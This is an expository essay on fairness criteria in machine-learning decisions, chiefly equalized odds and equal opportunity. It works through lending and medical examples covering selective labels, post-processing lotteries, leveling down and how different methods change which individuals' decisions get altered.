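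Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores Y. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) reports that when some outcomes in real datasets were changed, cutoffs chosen to satisfy parity held up better than cutoffs chosen to equalize error rates. But mistakes in the applicants' features could upset parity too. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022), Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy agree with Zafar and colleagues that biased records are a reason to compare acceptance rates instead of error rates, at least if the groups' true base rates are equal. However, they warn that parity may not help the people the records missed. For example, if a disease is harder to detect in one group, treating more of its members doesn't identify the ones who are ill.

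### Outcomes nobody observes

Researchers call the lack of outcomes for rejected applicants the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses in lending. The "known good-bad" approach uses data only from past borrowers and treats them as the whole population. "Reject inference" estimates the outcomes rejected applicants would have had.

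A lender that audits its own decisions with the first approach learns nothing about equal opportunity. It accepted every qualified borrower on its books, so its measured true positive rate is 100% in every group. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equal opportunity measured this way always holds. The measured false positive rate is also 100% in every group, because the lender also accepted every defaulter on its books.

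A lender that bases a new rule on records of past borrowers can overlook qualified people who were denied loans. Suppose group B has 30 qualified applicants, ten each with scores of 60, 70 and 80, and an earlier loan officer approved only those with 70 or 80. The lender now wants to accept half of the qualified people in each group. Its records show only 20 qualified people in group B, so it sets that group's cutoff at 80 and accepts ten of them. The true rate is ten out of 30, or 33%. If the officer had approved everyone in group A, the measured rate of 50% there would be correct. The new rule would then accept a smaller share of qualified people in group B than in group A, even though the lender's records would show equal rates.

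In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) study the unfairness that remains when a lender equalizes error rates using only applicants approved in the past. They prove that, under certain conditions, this residual unfairness harms the same group that the earlier decisions harmed. They also simulated 100,000 loan applicants who differed in their number of bank accounts and missed payments. For any cutoff in the advantaged group, the cutoff meant to match it in the disadvantaged group was higher when calculated from approved applicants than from all applicants. A lender can correct this by giving more weight to past borrowers who resemble the people missing from the data, but needs information about the full population.

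Reject inference can make a lender look better than it is. Valdrighi and colleagues derive the relation

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − rε/φ),

where r is the share of the group that the lender rejects, ε is the average error in the estimated outcomes of those rejected people, and φ is the share of the group that counts as qualified after the estimates are filled in. Suppose the lender accepts 15 of group B's 30 qualified applicants and rejects 78 people in all, 15 of whom would repay. If its model estimates that only five of the 78 would repay, then rε is −0.10 and φ is 0.20. The measured rate is 75%, while the true rate is 50%. The more pessimistic the model is about rejected members of group B, the fairer the lender seems to them.

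The surest way for a lender to learn whether the applicants it turns away would repay is to lend to some of them. The learning algorithm of Valdrighi and colleagues encourages such exploration, and in partly simulated tests it did about as well on fairness as an algorithm that was given every true outcome. But it may be unclear what a rejected applicant's outcome is. Either she would or would not have repaid, or there is no fact of the matter about a loan she never received. The mathematics works on both readings, but on the second it is hard to say that the lender rejected a qualified person, because no fact made her qualified.

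### Qualifications shaped by group membership

Even accurate records of every outcome would not explain why some people are qualified and others are not. Hertweck and colleagues separate three stages: a person's innate potential, the abilities she develops, and the measurements a decision maker sees. Better records would remove measurement bias, which enters between the abilities and the measurements. They would not remove what Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias, which enters earlier, when schooling, family income or connections let some people develop their potential and hold others back.

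The philosophers Castro, O'Brien and Schwan argue in *Fairness and Machine Fairness* that equalized odds is liable to miss unfairness when a protected attribute causes the difference in qualifications. In their example, a graduate program requires a test that is held only on a minority group's religious holiday. A few members of the group take it anyway. The test is perfectly accurate, so the error rates are zero in both groups, even though most of the minority group never had a chance to apply.

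This case is partly about who is included in the comparison, since someone who cannot take the test never becomes an applicant. In another of their cases, which is closer to life's bias, members of minority groups do poorly on a difficult admissions test because they cannot afford to prepare for it. If the program wants students who are already well prepared, and the test identifies them perfectly, equalized odds holds. A talented applicant who couldn't pay for a preparation course then counts as unqualified, and rejecting her counts as correct.

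Castro and colleagues think a fair procedure can also violate equalized odds. Suppose other employers discriminate against a minority, so many of its most capable members are still looking for work. An accurate but imperfect test may then identify a larger share of qualified minority applicants than of qualified majority applicants. That difference violates equalized odds, but the employer is helping people whom others have treated unjustly.

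Past injustice doesn't always mean a decision maker should disregard present abilities. Weerts and colleagues imagine a group with a higher rate of a deadly disease because its members live in areas without affordable, nutritious food. A preventive treatment helps people who would get the disease but has severe side effects for everyone else. If doctors treated both groups at the same rate, as though the disease were equally common, they would deny treatment to people in the disadvantaged group who need it. Here the outcome Y is a good guide to who should be treated, even though injustice helped cause it.

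Weerts and colleagues also see a possible case for equalized odds in lending when injustice has raised women's default rate. A woman who would repay is then more likely to be mistaken for a defaulter, and a more lenient cutoff for women could correct this. But equalizing the true positive rate is meant to help women who would repay despite the injustice, and a woman who would default because of it still counts as unqualified.

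### Equal outcomes and equal claims

Whether equalized odds is justified in a given case therefore depends on what the outcome shows about people's claims. Heidari and colleagues derive equalized odds much as Loi and colleagues do, by assuming that people with the same Y are alike in everything for which they are morally accountable. They warn that an outcome may reflect past injustice, and think equalized odds is a valid measure in a given setting only after someone has examined this assumption there.

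Heidari and colleagues also show that philosophers can disagree about who is alike. Alice has five years of education, Anna has three, Bob has five and Ben has seven. On a view they associate with John Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same job prospects. Luck egalitarians, who object to disadvantages that people did not choose, might instead compare each person with others of the same sex. Alice is the more educated of the two women and Ben of the two men, so they should have the same prospects, even though Ben has two more years of education. Equalized odds would need a different Y for each view.

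*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) defines the claim differentiator as the feature that gives people different claims to a benefit. Requiring equal opportunity in lending assumes that this feature is repayment, that only people who would repay have a claim to a loan, and that a loan is worth the same to each of them. One could dispute all of these assumptions. For instance, a loan might help a person who cannot repay it, or do her serious harm.

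In a medical example from Baumann and colleagues, Y is clearly the wrong feature. A hospital gives a new cancer drug only to patients who are likely to avoid side effects, because side effects are expensive to treat. Y = 1 means that a patient would avoid them. But a patient's chance of side effects arguably has no bearing on how much she deserves to live without cancer. If so, equalizing the hospital's error rates would group patients by cost but compare them as though they were grouped by need.

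Sources differ on how equal the claims of people with the same Y must be. Weerts and colleagues say that equalized odds assumes groups of people with the same Y are equally deserving on average. *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) requires that everyone with the same Y deserve the benefit equally. The weaker condition fits equalized odds, which constrains group averages, but it allows some qualified people to deserve a loan more than others, and equalized odds does not determine which of them should get one. Under the stronger condition, group B's 30 qualified applicants all have the same claim, so a lender that accepts the 15 men and rejects the 15 women treats equal claims unequally, even though its error rates match those in group A.

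## What enforcing equalized odds does to individuals

A lender whose error rates differ between groups has to change some of its decisions to satisfy equalized odds. It can alter the training data, build the requirement into training, or use post-processing, which adjusts the model's decisions without changing the model. Post-processing makes it easy to see who gains and who loses, because every applicant has one decision before the adjustment and one after.

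### Cutoffs and lotteries

Hardt and colleagues' method starts from an existing score. To set it up, the lender needs records that show how scores, groups and outcomes are related. The lender then decides on each applicant using only their score and group.

The lender first draws each group's ROC curve by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff. Suppose its data on group B have improved a little since the earlier example. At a false positive rate of 10%, it now identifies 60% of group B's qualified applicants, compared with 80% of group A's. Group A's curve lies above group B's everywhere between the endpoints.

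A lender can reach points below a group's curve by picking at random between a strict and a lenient cutoff for each applicant. The group's rates then fall on the straight line between the two cutoffs' points. Such lotteries can reach every point from the curve down to the diagonal, where the true and false positive rates are equal.

Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender can use only points that both groups can reach. Here those points lie on or below group B's curve, and the best ones lie on it. With more groups, the lowest curve at each false positive rate sets the limit.

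Suppose the lender leaves group B's cutoff where it is. Both groups must then have a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%. No single cutoff gives group A those rates, but a lottery between cutoffs of 40 and 80 does.

| Score in group A | Qualified | Unqualified | Chance of a loan before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 33 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 65 to 79 | 15 | 2 | 100% | 1 in 9 |
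| 40 to 64 | 12 | 16 | 0% | 1 in 9 |
| Under 40 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 0% |

On average, the lender now accepts 36 of the 60 qualified applicants (33 plus a ninth of 27) and 4 of the 40 unqualified ones (2 plus a ninth of 18). That is 12 fewer qualified people than before and the same number of unqualified ones. But the adjustment changes the chances of 45 people. Seventeen who were sure of a loan now have a 1 in 9 chance, as do 28 people with lower scores who previously had no chance.

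A lender that has only the model's yes-or-no decisions, not its scores, must use a cruder lottery. In each group, it sets one chance of a loan for people the model accepted and another for people the model rejected. Hardt and colleagues show that linear programming can find the four chances with the lowest expected cost. To reach the same rates in group A, the lender would have to turn away 9 of every 35 accepted applicants at random and accept 1 of every 35 rejected ones. Even an accepted applicant with a spotless record would then have a 26% chance of losing her loan, a risk the lender could spare her if it had scores.

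Equal opportunity doesn't need a lottery, because one cutoff per group is enough if the scores are fine-grained.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the original score is the best possible predictor, no other rule that satisfies equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the post-processed one. If the score is imperfect and no mistake has a loss greater than 1, the extra expected loss is at most 2√2 × d, where d measures how far the score is from the best one. Among people with the same group and outcome, the two scores may place different shares above a given cutoff, and d is the largest such difference across all cutoffs, groups and outcomes.

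*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) compared post-processing with newer methods. It trained 11,000 models using 20 combinations of standard and fairness methods, mostly to predict outcomes such as income or employment from US census surveys. On each main task, post-processing the single most accurate model matched or beat the accuracy of every other model with the same gap in error rates. The tests covered only data in tables, not images or text, and Hardt also co-wrote the paper that proposed post-processing for equalized odds. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) still describes post-processing as a standard tool for equalizing error rates.

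### The credit scores of 2003

Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, comparing Asian, Black, Hispanic and white non-Hispanic people. They counted a person as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their imaginary lender makes money on anyone with less than an 18% chance of default, which means that accepting a defaulter costs it about 4.6 times as much as rejecting someone who would repay.

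The profits in the table are shares of what the lender would earn if it chose the most profitable cutoff for each group.

| Policy | Share of maximum profit | Effect on people who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind (one cutoff for everyone) | 99.3% | Black people have a much harder time getting loans |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | Same share accepted in every group |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% | Same share in every group, but slightly lower than under equal opportunity |
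| Demographic parity | 69.8% | Black people have an easier time than others |

Equalized odds cost the lender 19.8% of its maximum profit, almost three times as much as equal opportunity did. The scores predicted default best for white people, but under equalized odds the lender could not use that extra accuracy. It had to predict as poorly for everyone as for the group whose defaults were hardest to predict, which made it more cautious. As a result, loans were slightly harder to get than under equal opportunity for people in all four groups who would have repaid.

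Some people gained compared with the most profitable policy. In each group, the average cutoff under equalized odds lay between the most profitable cutoff and the one for demographic parity. For Black applicants, that average was lower than the most profitable cutoff.

Hardt and colleagues calculated their results from old records and did not observe actual lending. They chose default on any account as the outcome because it made the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. People with an 18% chance of defaulting on at least one account had about a 2% chance of defaulting on a particular new loan. A lender that cared only about the new loan might therefore find a smaller difference between the two criteria.

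### The same chance for unlike applicants

Small and colleagues applied the same method to the 2003 scores, which they put on a different scale, and looked at what happened to individual applicants. White applicants with scores from 25 to 49.5 all have a 50% chance of a loan, although those at the two ends have very different risks of default. An applicant with 24.5 has no chance, although she is only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25.

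Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance and some white applicants have a 50% chance, but neither chance is open to the other group. Small and colleagues consider this a further kind of unfairness and propose that every chance open to one group should be open to the others. That complaint seems weaker, because a white applicant with a 50% chance is no better off if some Black applicant has one too. Hispanic applicants face no lottery, because the score predicts worst for them at the chosen point and a single cutoff is enough.

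To give applicants with higher scores a better chance of a loan, Small and colleagues replaced the flat chance with one that rises from 0% at the lower cutoff to 100% at the upper one. Across the four curve shapes they tried, the applicant scoring 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the applicant scoring 25. Accuracy hardly changed, rising by at most 0.016 percentage points for white applicants, and the remaining gaps in error rates were below 0.02 percentage points. When they chose the most accurate single cutoff for each group, the gap was 28 percentage points.

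They also applied their method to COMPAS scores, grouping people by both race and sex. Under the original lottery, white men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, even though men at the top of that range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The smoothed version gave riskier men a higher chance of the label and again had little effect on accuracy.

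Small and colleagues' method guarantees that the curve has no sudden jumps, but the curve can still be steep. In the lender's lottery for group A, the simplest version would raise an applicant's chance from 0% at a score of 40 to only 11% at about 76, and then to 100% at 80. Near the top, each point would add about 20 percentage points. The lender would also have to adjust the cutoffs to make the error rates equal again.

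Lotteries can help a decision maker treat similar people similarly. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) proves that in some problems no rule that always gives the same person the same answer can meet this requirement, but a rule that draws its cutoff at random from a smooth distribution can.

Many people would object to any lottery. Weerts and colleagues discuss the view that a good decision needs explicit reasons, which makes a coin toss less acceptable as the stakes rise. Two people with identical applications may get different answers, and it is hard to hold anyone responsible for the result. Nachum and Jiang (2019), in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions*, add that a lottery is capricious if applicants can enter only once and exploitable if they can keep trying. Someone in group A with a 1 in 9 chance on each application would have a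 69% chance of getting at least one loan if they could apply ten times.

A lottery is easier to defend for borderline cases, where nobody can tell who would repay. But Weerts and colleagues point out that a model's scores may not identify those cases correctly, and that the method doesn't limit how many people enter the lottery. In group A, the lottery covers 45 of 100 applicants, with scores from 40 to 79. Of the 17 applicants who scored 65 or above, 15 would repay, compared with only 12 of the 28 who scored 64 or below, so a lender could easily justify treating the higher scorers differently.

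### Leveling down

The lottery in group A doesn't help anyone in group B. Both before and after the adjustment, the lender accepts 18 of group B's 30 qualified applicants and 7 of its 70 unqualified ones. The adjustment is a case of leveling down, since it cuts group A's true positive rate from 80% to 60% by turning away 12 more people who would have repaid.

Weerts and colleagues explain that changing cutoffs cannot improve a group's predictions. Here it equalizes the rates only by making group A's predictions worse.

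They allow an exception when places are limited. If an employer has a fixed number of interviews, rejecting a qualified candidate from one group frees a place for someone in another. In medicine there may be no such benefit, since missing a disease in one patient doesn't help another.

The lender originally made 77 loans, 52 in group A and 25 in group B. After the adjustment, it makes 65. If it had to keep making 77, it might move both groups to a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of about 13%, provided group B's curve allowed it. It would then accept 21 qualified people in group B, three more than it did originally, and 42 in group A, six fewer. It would also make about 14 loans to people who would default, up from 11.

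*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) supports this remedy with simulations of a platform that has to show high-stakes advertisements fairly to different groups. When the effects of competition were large, the platform's best way to comply was to harm the better-off group, and nobody benefited. Requiring the platform to show as many of these advertisements as before prevented leveling down and shifted the burden to the platform.

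*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement. The system improved the measures named in the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Those measures did not protect against leveling down, and the evaluation recommends that future regulation address it explicitly. Neither advertising study tests equalized odds, but a lender can also meet that requirement by leveling down.

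A decision maker can avoid leveling down by improving results for the worst-off group instead of demanding equality. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) compares the two aims. Giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, whereas seeking equality can mean rejecting borderline members of the advantaged group. A lender that prioritized group B would keep group A's cutoff and accept more people from group B. It would violate equalized odds, and some of the new borrowers would default.

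Public opinion may also depend on why the results differ. In a survey reported in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), respondents were told that a model was 10% more accurate for one race than for another. They gave their highest average rating to the option that matched this difference. When the model was equally accurate for both races, they preferred the other options. People who accept unequal results in such a survey might still object if their own group got the worse predictions.

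### When members of every group lose

Enforcement can also harm people in both groups at once. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) applied the 1.5% screening cutoff from the earlier diabetes example to data on 18,000 American adults. With that cutoff, doctors would fail to screen 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes.

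Doctors could make the two rates equal, at 0.7%, by screening White patients with a risk above 0.9% and Asian patients with a risk above 2.5%. White patients with risks between 0.9% and 1.5% would then get tests that are not worth the trouble, and Asian patients, the group at higher risk, would miss useful tests if their risk was between 1.5% and 2.5%. Nobody's screening decision would improve by the original standard.

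This example equalizes only the share of ill patients whom doctors miss, which is equal opportunity. Full equalized odds would also require the share of healthy patients who are tested to be equal across groups. The result assumes that 1.5% is the right cutoff for everyone.

### Decisions that move back and forth

A lender rarely has to make error rates exactly equal and usually allows some gap. Nachum and Jiang call a method slack-consistent if shrinking the allowed gap moves each applicant's chance of approval in only one direction, and they show that common methods lack this property.

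Their simplest example uses demographic parity and two groups of equal size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the first group, 60% of people with scores below 0.5 are qualified, as are none of those between 0.5 and 0.75 and all of those above 0.75. In the second group, only people with scores between 0.25 and 0.75 are qualified. A lender wants to make as few mistakes as possible using one cutoff per group.

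| Allowed gap in acceptance rates | Cutoff in first group | Cutoff in second group | Someone in the first group with a score of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.75 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| 10 percentage points | 0.15 | 0.25 | Accepted |
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | Rejected |

This applicant gets a loan because of a moderate fairness requirement but loses it under a stricter one. She would have trouble understanding what the requirement did for her, since neither her application nor her group has changed.

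The reversal happens here because the scores rank people badly. Nachum and Jiang prove that a reversal cannot happen under demographic parity or equal opportunity if the scores are true probabilities that take group membership into account and the lender can use lotteries. Without lotteries, it can happen even with such scores. A lender that avoids lotteries because they seem capricious may therefore allow reversals, which also make its decisions unpredictable.

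They also tested these two requirements on real data on the incomes of 48,842 people, crime in 1,994 communities and reoffending by 7,918 defendants. In most cases, the post-processing cutoffs moved back and forth as the allowed gap changed. When they built the requirement into the training of simple linear models, even the average prediction for a whole group often moved back and forth. They did not test equalized odds, but expected their conclusions to extend to it.

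### Different people under different methods

Two lenders can also satisfy a requirement equally well while changing the decisions for different people. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared several fairness methods on five datasets. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary model and then produced fairer ones with similar accuracy and fairness scores where possible. Three of the methods were for equalized odds, including the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues.

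In each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method had it changed by all of them. Whether an applicant got a loan could therefore depend on which method a programmer happened to choose.

Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in the models' quality. On the COMPAS data, the post-processed model was about 74% accurate and the other two were 64% and 63% accurate, so a careful developer would have had a reason to choose it. Post-processing also did not improve fairness on every dataset. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, the gaps in true and false positive rates added up to 8.8 percentage points after post-processing, slightly more than the ordinary model's 8.7.

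Repeating the same method can change who is affected. Krco and colleagues trained each method ten times. On the income data, one method that builds demographic parity into training changed about 19% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decisions changed in all ten runs. Post-processing for demographic parity was much more stable, changing 8.6% of decisions in an average run, with 8.5% of people having their decisions changed in all ten.

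Fairness requirements are not the only source of arbitrary decisions, since models trained only for accuracy can also differ in their decisions about the same person. But Krco and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fairness requirements make these differences worse. An applicant who loses a loan to make the rates equal can reasonably ask why the lender chose her and not someone else in her group. The lender can't justify that choice by citing equalized odds, because it constrains only averages.

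Some methods make these choices especially hard to explain. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a variant, in a widely used software toolkit, meant to bring error rates closer together while keeping scores calibrated. It replaces some people's scores with their group's base rate. In group A, an applicant with a 95% chance of repaying and one with a 5% chance could both receive the group's 60% base rate as their score. *BiMi Sheets* warns that the method sacrifices performance for one group and doesn't guarantee fairness.

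Recent work pays more attention to which decisions change. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports the share of decisions on which its method intervenes, along with accuracy and the remaining gaps between groups. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) aims to correct an existing model by making only a few changes, all of which people can understand. Making fewer changes limits disruption, but a lender still has to justify each one, and an explanation would help a rejected applicant only if the reason applied to her.

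### Loans to people who will default

So far, we have counted a loan as a benefit, but Weerts and colleagues assume that it benefits only borrowers who repay and harms those who default. Many fairness methods minimize the decision maker's mistakes while equalizing rates, but don't account for how each decision affects the person who receives it.

In group A, the lottery gives 28 people with scores from 40 to 64 a 1 in 9 chance of a loan. Of these, 12 would repay and 16 would default, so on average the lottery gives loans to 1.3 people who benefit and 1.8 whom the loan harms. Meanwhile, people with higher scores lose their loans, even though they are much more likely to benefit.

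Equal opportunity can put more borrowers at risk because it does not limit false positives. Suppose the lender lowers group B's cutoff to raise its true positive rate from 60% to 80%, and this raises the false positive rate from 10% to 30%. Six more people in group B get loans they will repay, and 14 more get loans they will default on. Equal opportunity thus makes loans easier to get for people in minority groups who will default. Hardt and colleagues accept this because the lender bears the cost and can respond by predicting better. But borrowers who default also bear a cost, and they cannot improve the lender's predictions.

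Equalized odds offers some protection here. The lender could not give loans to 30% of the people in group B who would default but only 10% of those in group A. The second equation is usually seen as preventing a lender from being more generous to unqualified people in one group. If loans harm people who default, it also prevents the lender from exposing them to more harm in one group than in the other.

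The protection is limited, because the lender can also make the rates equal by making more bad loans in group A. Weerts and colleagues note that even when error rates are equal, the same mistake may hurt one group more than another, as when a needless treatment has worse effects on patients in poor health.

The harm also depends on how a study defines default. In the 2003 credit data, a person counted as unqualified after falling behind on any account, but many such people might have repaid a new loan. Refusing them a loan that could have helped them may have done harm, even though the refusal counted as a correct decision in the error rates.

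### Better predictions instead

Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when a decision maker can no longer invest in better features and more data. If better data on group B brought its rates up to group A's, the 12 people in group A would keep their loans, six additional qualified people in group B would get one, and nobody would have to enter a lottery.

Leaving out one feature can change who gets screened for diabetes. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their model, it gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the cutoff for screening. Among Asian patients with that estimate, close to 2% had diabetes. Of all Asian patients, nearly 14% could expect to benefit from screening but would not have been offered it under this model. Of all White patients, about 9% would have been screened even though they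 could not expect to benefit. Adding race and ethnicity corrected these systematic errors in both groups.

Better predictions for each person do not always produce equal error rates. Doctors using the more accurate model with a single cutoff still missed a larger share of the White patients with diabetes. They could accept this gap, or change the cutoffs to close it and make decisions worse for some patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that there may be good reasons to leave race out of medical decisions, such as the concern that using it could encourage false beliefs in biological differences between races.

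Cruz and Hardt's results also support working on accuracy first. If a model trained with a fairness method was the most accurate after they removed the effect of the constraint, they took this as a sign that the method had found better risk scores. A lender could use those scores whether or not it then equalized the error rates.

More data will not always help. Weerts and colleagues note that the available information may not predict the outcome well enough for one group. If a disease produces few early symptoms in some patients, doctors may have no better test to offer them. Adding random mistakes for everyone else would equalize the error rates, but it would not help doctors find the disease in those patients sooner.
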